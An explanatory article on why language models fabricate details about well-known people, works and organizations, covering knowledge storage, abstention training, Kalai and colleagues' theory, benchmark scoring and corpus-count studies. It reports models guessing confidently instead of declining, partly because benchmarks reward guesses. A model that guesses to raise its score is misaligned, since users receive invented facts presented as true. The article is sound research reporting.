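# Fabricated details about famous people, works and organizations in language models

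## Well-known subjects and facts the model does not hold

Large language models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Some of these concern well-known subjects, such as a celebrated scientist, a classic novel or a large company. The model has plenty of information about the subject but lacks the one fact the user wants, so it makes something up, such as a paper the scientist never wrote, a quotation nobody said or a director who does not exist. Yet when asked a similar question about a complete stranger, the model will often reply that it does not know.

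The researcher Adam Kalai is well known in his field. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. One gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (2002), another "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and the third "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All the titles and years were wrong, though each title was plausible for a machine-learning theorist.

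### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given any text, the procedure computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats a language model simply as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. This means that a model that gives every sequence some probability, as most do, will sometimes produce a false one, and how often depends on its training.

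Training begins with a stage called pretraining, in which developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the words that actually came next. The result is a base model, which imitates the text. After "The capital of Portugal is", it gives nearly all the probability to "Lisbon". After "The sculptor Edda Marwick was born in" (the name is made up), it spreads the probability over many towns, and the software running the model still picks one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model in training must always guess the next word.

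A language model holds a fact if its trained weights make the correct words likely without the model looking anything up. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on roughly how this happens. The early layers of the network gather information about the subject at the position of its name. The middle layers carry that information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the attribute that completes the sentence. For a famous subject, the early layers have a great deal to gather even when the requested attribute is missing.

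Whether a model appears to have stored a fact depends on how it is tested. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the original article text up to just before the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question with the text in view. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two in the usual direction (where did this band first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played here?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (generating intermediate text before the answer). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

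The standard is strict, because a model fails if it gets any of the four questions wrong, even a reversed one. The encoding figures, on the other hand, probably make the models look better than they are, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training. The difference between a fact the model never encoded and one it cannot recall still matters for what "stored" means. But a user who receives a wrong date cannot tell which of the two happened, and the invented date does the same damage either way. For practical purposes, a fact that the model has encoded but cannot recall when asked counts as missing.

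Models learn to decline, or reply that they don't know instead of answering, during post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the base model into a chat model. The research literature also calls this abstention. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call it "knowledge refusal" to distinguish it from refusals on safety grounds, and note that the developers of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 explicitly trained for it. For Gemma 2, Google added training examples that encourage refusal. In at least one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining became the default, and an internal signal that the name is known switches it off.

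Even after post-training, models often guess when they do not know a fact. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares how models respond to factual questions that they fail to answer correctly. Most of the open models and two of the three leading commercial ones guessed on almost every such question. The results call for some caution because the developers' own models scored best. The measure also covers only failures, so a model that rarely fails can still score badly. Smaller models also did poorly on a broader test in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten of them questions that had no available answer, for instance because the accompanying passage did not contain it. On average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the time, with a range of 11% to 41%.

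### Subject, relation, answer

A factual question has three parts. The subject is who or what the question is about, the relation is what the user wants to know about the subject, and the answer is the correct reply. In "Where was Marie Curie born?" the subject is Marie Curie, the relation is place of birth and the answer is Warsaw. Researchers often build tests from databases that store facts in this form. Cheang and colleagues, for example, turned entries in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, into fill-in-the-blank sentences.

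Distinguishing popularity from co-occurrence is useful because popularity describes only the subject. It is how much people write or read about the subject, and researchers usually measure it by Wikipedia page views. Co-occurrence is how often the subject and the answer appear together in text like the model's training data. One can be high while the other is low. Thousands of books discuss Marie Curie, but hardly any mention her landladies. An obscure engineer may appear in only five documents, all of which name the valve he patented.

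Whether a model is familiar with a subject and whether it holds the fact being asked about can therefore vary separately, which gives four kinds of question. The two people in the lower row are made up, and the entries assume a typical chat model without web access.

| | The model holds the fact | The model does not hold the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar subject** | "In which city was Marie Curie born?" The model answers correctly. | "What was the name of Marie Curie's first landlady in Paris?" The model should decline. The likely error is a plausible French surname. |
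| **Unfamiliar subject** | "What did the engineer Otto Brennick patent?" His name always appears beside the same valve. The model may answer correctly or decline needlessly. | "Where did Tilda Varnock go to school?" She is a private person. The model should decline and often does. |

Fabricated details about famous people, works and organizations fall in the top right cell, where the subject is familiar but the fact is missing. The reply should be the same as for Tilda Varnock, but the name in the question appeared many thousands of times in the model's training data.

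The usual ways of sorting subjects into "known" and "unknown" miss this cell. Ferrando and colleagues counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong. That was a reasonable way to get two clearly different groups, but a model that gets a basketball player's birthplace and team right may still not hold the player's draft year. A question about that draft year belongs in the top right cell even though the player counts as "known".

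Language models can lack many facts about well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues sorted their subjects into three bands by page views and checked the answers of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. In the least-viewed band, 5% of its answers were correct. In the most-viewed band, 52% were correct, so nearly half of its answers about the most popular subjects were wrong. The fill-in-the-blank format encourages the model to answer, so these figures overstate the errors a chat user would see. The larger models of 2026 hold many more facts, but given the recall failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, it would be surprising if they had no such gaps.

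### Errors that look the same from outside

Several other faults cause false statements about well-known subjects. They have different causes and often different remedies, so an audit that treats them as one fault will misidentify the cause.

A model that names a company's previous chief executive has stored a fact that was once correct but went out of date after training ended. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), a study of how well models list researchers' coauthors, faced this problem in scoring. The scholarly databases Google Scholar and OpenAlex keep adding papers and collaborators after a model's training ends, so a coauthor missing from the model's list may be a recent one. Calderon and colleagues avoided the problem by using only facts that do not change over time.

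Models also repeat false things that people have written. Kalai and colleagues note that a large body of text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. When a model repeats a saying that people wrongly credit to someone, such as a line that Einstein never spoke, the error is an inherited misattribution. The model has learned the false statement exactly as it learns true ones, and a search of older text will turn up the source. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a base model would produce errors even if its training text contained none, so copying cannot account for all of them.

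Mix-ups between people who share a name are harder to spot, because every detail may be true of one of them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names from Wikipedia, shared by 4.6 people on average, and had five models write biographies from retrieved Wikipedia passages. One biography of "Dick Hanley" combined a swimmer's birth year, 1936, with an American football figure's death year, 1970. It scored 100% on a standard accuracy measure, which checks each claim separately. Chiang and Lee built a stricter measure, which requires all claims that seem to describe one person to be true of the same real person. Under this measure, two open models' scores in human ratings fell by 8% to 16%. The next case shows the same fault in newer models.

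When a chatbot or search engine summarises web pages it has fetched, a false statement can come from the pages or from a misreading of them, and the model's weights may contribute little. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that a Google search summary had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* quotes a Google spokesperson on cases in which the feature misinterprets web content. MacIsaac sued, then ended the suit in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). Neither the shared name nor the garbled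 search involves a gap in what the model had stored about him.

### Two shapes of invention

The remaining inventions differ in how much real information surrounds them. A profile-consistent error is a false detail that fits what is widely known of the subject. Cheang and colleagues give the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but his name appears with Chicago so often that a model can readily produce that city instead. His real birthplace is also widely published, so a large model will seldom get this one wrong. The same kind of association presumably causes more errors where the right answer is rare in print, as with the Curie question.

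In wholesale invention, the model has little information about the subject and makes up nearly everything in its reply. The counterpart in the same paper is Brenda Johnston, a name the model has no information about. It completes her birthplace as "Portland", a city with no connection to her. A full biography from the same model would also invent her school, career and family.

Cheang and colleagues call the Obama type an "associated" hallucination and the Johnston type an "unassociated" one. To tell them apart, they block the flow of information from the subject's name and measure how far the model's prediction shifts. A wrong answer counts as associated if the shift is larger than the average for correct answers. This distinction is close to the one between errors that fit the subject's profile and wholesale inventions, but the two do not match exactly, because a reader judges whether a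 false detail fits by its content.

### People, works and organizations

The grid applies to works and organizations as well as people. A novel has an author, a publisher and a year of first printing, and a charity has a founder, a head office and a treasurer. A model can lack any of these details even when the novel or charity is famous. A question about a person can also lead a model to invent a work, as happened with the question about Kalai's dissertation.

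Experiments support treating different types of names alike. Ferrando and colleagues looked in Gemma 2 for features, patterns of internal activity that can be linked to a concept. They found one feature that was active on names the model could recall facts about and another that was active on names it could not. Both worked across basketball players, films, songs and cities. The Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" activated the first feature, and the made-up "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second. Entity recognition is the usual term for a model's internal detection that it has information about a name. Organizations were not among the four types tested, but *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) includes them in its method for writing test questions, which replaces the name in a real question with a fictional name of the same type (person, organization, published work or product).

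Fictional names test the bottom row of the grid. The top right cell is harder to study because it needs a real, famous name and a fact the model lacks, and experimenters must confirm separately for each model that the fact is missing. It is still unclear why recognising a name suppresses declining when the model lacks the requested fact, which researchers call a misfire. It is also unclear how the resulting errors differ from errors about obscure subjects, both in content and in how easy they are to catch. This difference matters in practice. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline instead of producing unassociated errors, it declined on 82% of such cases. With the same kind of training on associated errors, which cluster on popular subjects, the rate was 33%.

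## Theory: why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain in two steps why models produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. Pretraining leads a base model to make up facts that its training text does not repeat. Developers then compare finished models using tests that reward guessing. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026.

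### Prediction and truth

The argument goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which gives the example of a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named café last Tuesday. People write many such sentences, so a good predictor of text should expect them. But if a model composes one itself, the sentence will almost certainly be false, because the vast majority of possible lunches never happened.

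Kalai and Vempala consider only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. (Arithmetic does not count, since a model can learn how to do it.) They assume ideal training text, made up of n independent documents with no falsehoods and at most one fact each. Then, with at least 99% probability, any training method satisfies:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

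The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a falsehood. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies in text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large.

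Facts that appear only once show how much the text has left out. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species she saw only once. Her next sighting then has about a 5% chance of being a species new to her list. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it also applies to facts.

### From judging replies to producing them

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". It compares generating a reply with the easier task of judging whether a given reply is valid. Half the items in this imaginary test are valid replies from the training distribution, and half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge if we count a reply as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

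err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here err is the base model's rate of false replies, and m is the share of test items it misjudges. V is the largest number of acceptable replies to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong replies to any question. δ (delta) measures miscalibration. For the set of replies that the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between the set's total probability under the model and under the training distribution.

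The proof considers the two ways to misjudge a reply. The first is to give a false reply a probability above 1/E. The model then generates that reply at least that often, which is at least twice the reply's weight in the test. The second is to give a true reply a probability of 1/E or less. Calibration requires the model to give the replies below this threshold as much total probability as the training distribution does. At most V of them per question are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so valid replies contribute at most V/E to that total. The rest goes to false replies.

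Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling some probabilities up or down. The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Pretraining steers away from such a model because it predicts text very poorly. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

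### The singleton rate, with numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Examples that say "I don't know" do not count as answers. With at least 99% probability, every training method satisfies:

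err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is V, since the correct answer and "I don't know" are both acceptable, and ln is the natural logarithm.

A hypothetical training set contains 100 million birthday statements, all in the same day-and-month format. Of these, 80 million repeat the birthdays of well-known people. The other 20 million each give the birthday of someone whose date appears nowhere else in the set.

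| Term | In this example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sr | 20 million ÷ 100 million | 20.0% |
| 2/E | 364 wrong dates for each person | 0.5% |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | N = 100 million | 1.5% |
| δ | perfect calibration assumed | 0% |
| Lowest possible error rate | | 18.0% |

No calibrated base model trained on this text can get its rate of false birthdays below 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that would keep the rate to about 20.1% here, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest achievable rate. The lower bound weakens with less data, dropping to 7.7% for one million statements with the same singleton rate.

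The method that achieves 20.1% memorises every birthday it sees, including those of the 20 million people who appear once, so the errors need not fall on them. For people whose birthdays never appeared, it picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. The number of people who appear once indicates how often people with unseen birthdays will come up.

### Why fame does not help

The singleton rate counts questions, and a question combines a subject with a relation. Suppose the training text mentions a composer a million times without naming her first piano teacher, and never mentions a plumber at all. The model never saw who first taught either of them piano, so its training would have gone exactly the same way whatever the answers were. The proof relies on this fact, which holds for the composer despite her million mentions, so those mentions cannot help the model guess her teacher's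 name.

Fame helps a model get a fact right when it leads people to repeat that fact. Einstein's birthday appears many times in training data, and models seldom get it wrong. If a fact appears only once, other mentions of its subject add no repetitions of that fact. A model with perfect memory would still retain it, but a real network may not.

Real facts are rarely this arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and make fewer errors. Similarly, knowing that the composer grew up in Vienna makes some teachers' names more likely. If this cuts 500 equally likely names to 50, the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.2% to 2%. The guess is still wrong 98% of the time, but it sounds much more convincing.

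Publications are an awkward case for the theory. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and other people cite it, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala concluded that pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent references, yet models are notorious for inventing them. This does not contradict the bound, which only sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may be the cause, since it stores titles less reliably than a database would. This probably explains the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation. The finding by Calderon and colleagues that large models often cannot recall facts they have encoded probably fits this explanation too. For well-known people, the singleton rate can therefore explain only some of the errors.

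### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Post-training could remove many of these errors, but developers also want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Over 1,000 unseen birthdays, a model that guesses would earn about 2.7 points on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer with invented details.

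If each error loses L points, a guess with probability p of being correct scores p − L(1 − p) on average. Guessing then beats declining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost per error (L) | Guess only if more than | Average score, random birthday | Average score, 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | +0.003 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.99 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −2.99 | +0.20 |
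| 9 | 90% sure | −8.97 | −1.00 |

Two of OpenAI's own models show the effect. In a September 2025 article, Kalai and colleagues compared them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy. If each error loses a point, the older model scores −51 and the newer one −4, both below the zero that a model would get by declining every question.

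### The proposed change

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty written into each question, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They also want the established benchmarks to do this, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

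In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues call such questions "open rubric" and try the approach on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They add a check in which each model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they do not. Under ordinary scoring, with no rule stated, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out.

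When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the check raised every model's score, including Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a more careful version of the same model. Nobody trained a model under the new scoring, so the experiment does not show that changing the benchmarks would produce models that guess less. That conclusion also assumes, plausibly, that developers build what the leaderboards reward.

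### Objections and later work

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, examines how much the earlier bound depends on its assumptions. If we assume only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the bound's error term grows with the amount of training text. The bound becomes trivial once the number of training documents exceeds U/K − 1, where U is the number of unseen statements and K is the maximum number of true ones. With a million unseen statements for every true one, that happens at about a million documents. Also assuming that unseen statements are equally likely to appear in text removes the problem. *Innovation* therefore treats whether calibrated models must hallucinate at all separately from how often they do, and adds new lower bounds on the rate.

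The equal-likelihood assumptions fit famous subjects worst, because a model has learned enough about them to assign some unseen statements much higher probability than others. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows for unequal odds but weakens as the odds become more uneven.

Experiments also provide some evidence. Miao and Kearns studied hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration together in 2025, and Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up work largely supports the relationship.

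Kalai and colleagues also answer the objection that web search will solve the problem. They say search does reduce hallucinations, but ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. They concede that their own proposal, a test that states the penalty for wrong answers, is less like ordinary use, because real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. Such a test measures whether a model can follow a stated level of caution, but not whether it can work out for itself that a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film title.

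### Declining about strangers

None of this explains why a famous name makes a trained model less likely to decline to answer. In the singleton theorem, each question has a fixed probability of getting an answer rather than "I don't know" in the training text, and a calibrated base model reproduces that probability. The theorem does not connect it to fame. Scoring does not explain the difference either. A random guess at an unseen birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, whether the person is a film star or a stranger, so a model that only maximized its score would guess about both.

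Kalai and colleagues (2025) come closest to this problem with an example about language. A small model that knows no Māori can answer a Māori question with "I don't know," but a model that knows a little has to estimate how sure it is. A stranger's name is like the first case and a celebrity's is like the second, which would explain why models find it harder to judge what they know about celebrities. But that difficulty could just as well make a model too cautious, and with famous names models tend to be too confident.

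## Corpus counts: fame versus co-occurrence with the answer

The singleton-rate bound depends on how many times a question is answered in the training text. Researchers outside AI companies can seldom check this because developers rarely publish the text, so they estimate it from Wikipedia, Wikidata and catalogues of scholarly papers. The estimates let them compare two explanations for a correct answer, that the training text contained a lot about the subject or that it repeated the requested fact many times.

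Counting mentions is laborious even with the full training text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) decided against it in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, partly because software would have to link names to the right people and places across billions of words, and the results could be noisy. They also had no access to the training text of GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

### Three measures

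| Measure | How researchers estimate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | Views of its Wikipedia page, or the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers it | Which facts about the subject people write down |
| Subject and relation together | Passages that connect the subject with, say, a place of education | Statements outside the text that researchers search |
| Subject and answer together (co-occurrence) | Documents that name both | Why the two names appear together |

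To put numbers on the earlier examples, suppose a collection of ten million documents contains the following (all the counts are made up):

| Question | Documents naming the subject | Documents stating the relation | Documents naming subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Marie Curie born? | 60,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Who was her first landlady in Paris? | 60,000 | 4 | 1 |
| What did Otto Brennick patent? | 5 | 5 | 5 |

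Curie's popularity is the same in both of her rows, so a forecast based on popularity alone would give a model the same chance of answering each question correctly. But Warsaw appears in 30% of the 60,000 documents about Curie, while the landlady appears in only one. Warsaw's co-occurrence count is higher than the number of documents stating where Curie was born because some documents mention the city for other reasons, such as the radium institute she helped found there.

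Counts can also show which wrong answers often appear with a person's name. Curie's sister Bronisława, who took her in when she first came to Paris, might appear with her in 2,000 of these documents. A model completing a sentence about who gave Curie a room would then have seen the sister's name with Curie's far more often than the landlady's.

### From page views to counts of text

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata entries and covering 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They tested ten models without web access and compared accuracy with monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every relation. The correlation was roughly 0.1 for a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, and 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3.

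Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo with 6 billion weights got 15% right, the 20-billion version 16% and GPT-3 19%. Accuracy also depended on which relation the question asked about. Models often named the right country for obscure subjects, probably because a name gives a clue to nationality, and they could answer "red" to a question about colour and sometimes be right. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of what a model has stored.

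At about the same time, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that contained both a question's subject and its answer. According to Mallen and colleagues' summary, accuracy on standard question sets rose with the number of such documents in the pretraining text. Co-occurrence is closer to the quantity in the theory, but nobody can compute it without knowing the answer. Page views can be looked up from the question alone, so Mallen and colleagues could use them to decide when a system should search for help.

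Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, wrote 14,837 questions covering 32 relations and tested ten models, from Flan-T5 with 60 million weights to GPT-4. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of times Wikipedia's article summaries linked the subject and the relation, and with the number of times they mentioned the subject. It did not rise consistently with page views, which count readers. A burst of readers adds no text to a model's training data.

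The count of subject and relation is closer to a co-occurrence count than its name suggests. Software listed the entities in each summary and looked for matching facts in Wikidata. A summary that named both George H. W. Bush and Yale would therefore probably count towards "educated at", even if it didn't say that he studied there.

Bush is a useful case because he ranked at about the 90th percentile for fame among the subjects in the set, but the pair of Bush and "educated at" ranked only at the 42nd. GPT-3.5 still correctly answered "Yale University". But when a search tool gave it a passage about his presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M campus, it answered "Texas A&M University".

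The same thing happened across the group of well-covered subjects with rarely stated relations. A standard keyword search found a passage containing the answer less than 60% of the time, because so many passages mention the subject. The Llama and GPT models, answering from memory, did at least as well as the search. Large models can evidently hold many less-repeated facts about famous subjects. But "rarely stated" here meant five mentions or fewer in Wikipedia's summaries, and a fact in that group may still appear thousands of times elsewhere, so Curie's landlady is a much harder case.

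### Which count goes with correct answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared all the main quantities together. They used 10,964 questions about the directors of films, 2,157 about the performers of songs and 13,309 about the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the subject, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia documents that named both subject and answer. The six models were Llama 3 8B, four Qwen models from Alibaba with 7 to 32 billion weights, and GPT-3.5, which they call ChatGPT.

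Popular subjects also tend to have high co-occurrence counts, so a simple correlation cannot separate the two. Ni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations. They ranked the questions on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that the other measures could account for, and correlated what remained with accuracy. A value of zero means that a measure has no remaining correlation with accuracy once the others are accounted for.

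| Questions | Co-occurrence with the correct answer | Popularity of the subject | Popularity of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (6 models) | 0.08 to 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.32 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Songs (6 models) | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Basketball (3 models) | 0.07 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.32 |

Co-occurrence had the highest value in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. On songs, it came first for every model. On films, the film's popularity was close behind and came first for two models. Ni and colleagues left the three Qwen2.5 models out of the basketball figures because those models got so few answers right.

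Co-occurrence also predicted accuracy least well for basketball players, who rarely appear in Wikipedia alongside their home towns. For the typical birthplace that GPT-3.5 got right, three documents mentioned both the player and the place, compared with one document for the typical birthplace it missed. The two smaller models did best when the correct city was widely known, as would someone who guessed a large city every time.

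Ni and colleagues also divided co-occurrence by the subject's popularity, to see whether a fact dominates what people write about the subject. Among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, those with a higher ratio had higher accuracy, which seems to suggest that models are less accurate about more famous subjects. But the partial correlations, which hold co-occurrence constant, link popularity with higher accuracy or with no difference. The results probably conflict because a higher ratio can come from a few more co-occurrences as well as from a less popular subject, and grouping similar counts does not fully remove the effect of the extra co-occurrences.

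### What appears in place of the missing answer

Ni and colleagues then compared each wrong answer with the truth. For GPT-3.5, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the question set, and 20% to 40% co-occurred more often with the subject. An example of the first would be a better-known director, and of the second the film's producer. The other five models gave this picture:

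| Questions | Wrong answer more popular than the truth | Wrong answer co-occurs more with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Songs | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Basketball | 69–79% | 33–47% |

If a model picked each wrong answer at random from the correct answers to other questions, the wrong answer would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The shares for films and songs are close to that baseline. GPT-3.5's typical wrong director was less well known than the right one, with pages in 5 languages compared with 21. The evidence that models replace missing answers with more famous ones is therefore weak for films and songs.

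The fame explanation has much better support for birthplaces. GPT-3.5's typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplace, and the model often repeated the same cities, giving about one different city for every seven or eight wrong answers. The list of possible cities is short and the big ones are widely known, while a film could have any of thousands of directors.

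For the three Qwen2.5 models, the typical wrong director or performer never shared a Wikipedia document with the film or song, so the models were not usually picking up a name from nearby text. This also limits how well co-occurrence can explain profile-consistent errors. A wrong director may still fit the film's country and genre, but a count of shared documents cannot detect that.

### Confidence in wrong answers

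The same counts help explain which errors a model gives high probability. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Qwen2.5 7B got 4% of the basketball birthplaces right, with an average confidence of 0.79.

Among wrong answers about films and songs, the models' confidence rose with how often the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject. The partial correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5 on films and 0.66 on songs, and between 0.14 and 0.46 for the other models. The correlation did not fall as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. A wrong name that often appears near the subject is therefore a dangerous error, because it is hard to detect from the probability the model assigns to it.

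For basketball players, co-occurrence with the wrong city had almost no link to confidence, probably because nearly all the counts were tiny. The player's popularity was the best predictor for all three models, with partial correlations of 0.16 to 0.17. The models tended to be more confident in a wrong birthplace when the player was better known, which is the closest any of these data come to the case of a famous subject and a missing fact. The link is weak, though, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for under 3% of the variation in the rankings.

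Ni and colleagues also tried using the counts to catch errors. They trained a small network to estimate whether an answer was correct from the model's confidence and three counts based on the generated answer (the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer and their co-occurrence). Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. A network given only the model's confidence corrected the overall scale almost as well, so most of that improvement did not need the counts. The counts mainly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a single cut-off for accepting an answer, the accuracy of this classification rose from 77.1% to 83.7%. An application could use the network to check answers, but it would need a corpus to count in.

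### A formula for scholarly references

GPT-3.5 is old, and the open models in that comparison are small. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Energy" (8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue) to "School dropout prevention in rural areas" (32 works). An automated service called SourceVerify checked the 8,913 references, and another language model judged whether each was relevant. Because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, his four co-authors did the human check of its accuracy. In that check, SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed a fabricated reference as real.

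For 16 models with known sizes, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Quality runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies a score for how real the references are by a score for relevance. P is the number of weights in billions, and S is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The published values give these predictions:

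| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size has a larger effect than topic frequency. Multiplying the number of weights by ten raises the input to σ by 1.48. The same rise from topic frequency would take about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

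The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Models of equal size differed by up to 0.23 in quality, presumably because of their training. The formula is also less certain than its narrow margins suggest, because the uncertainty estimates treat all 384 points as independent, although each model supplies 24 of them.

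At the bottom of the S-shaped curve, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could confirm 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

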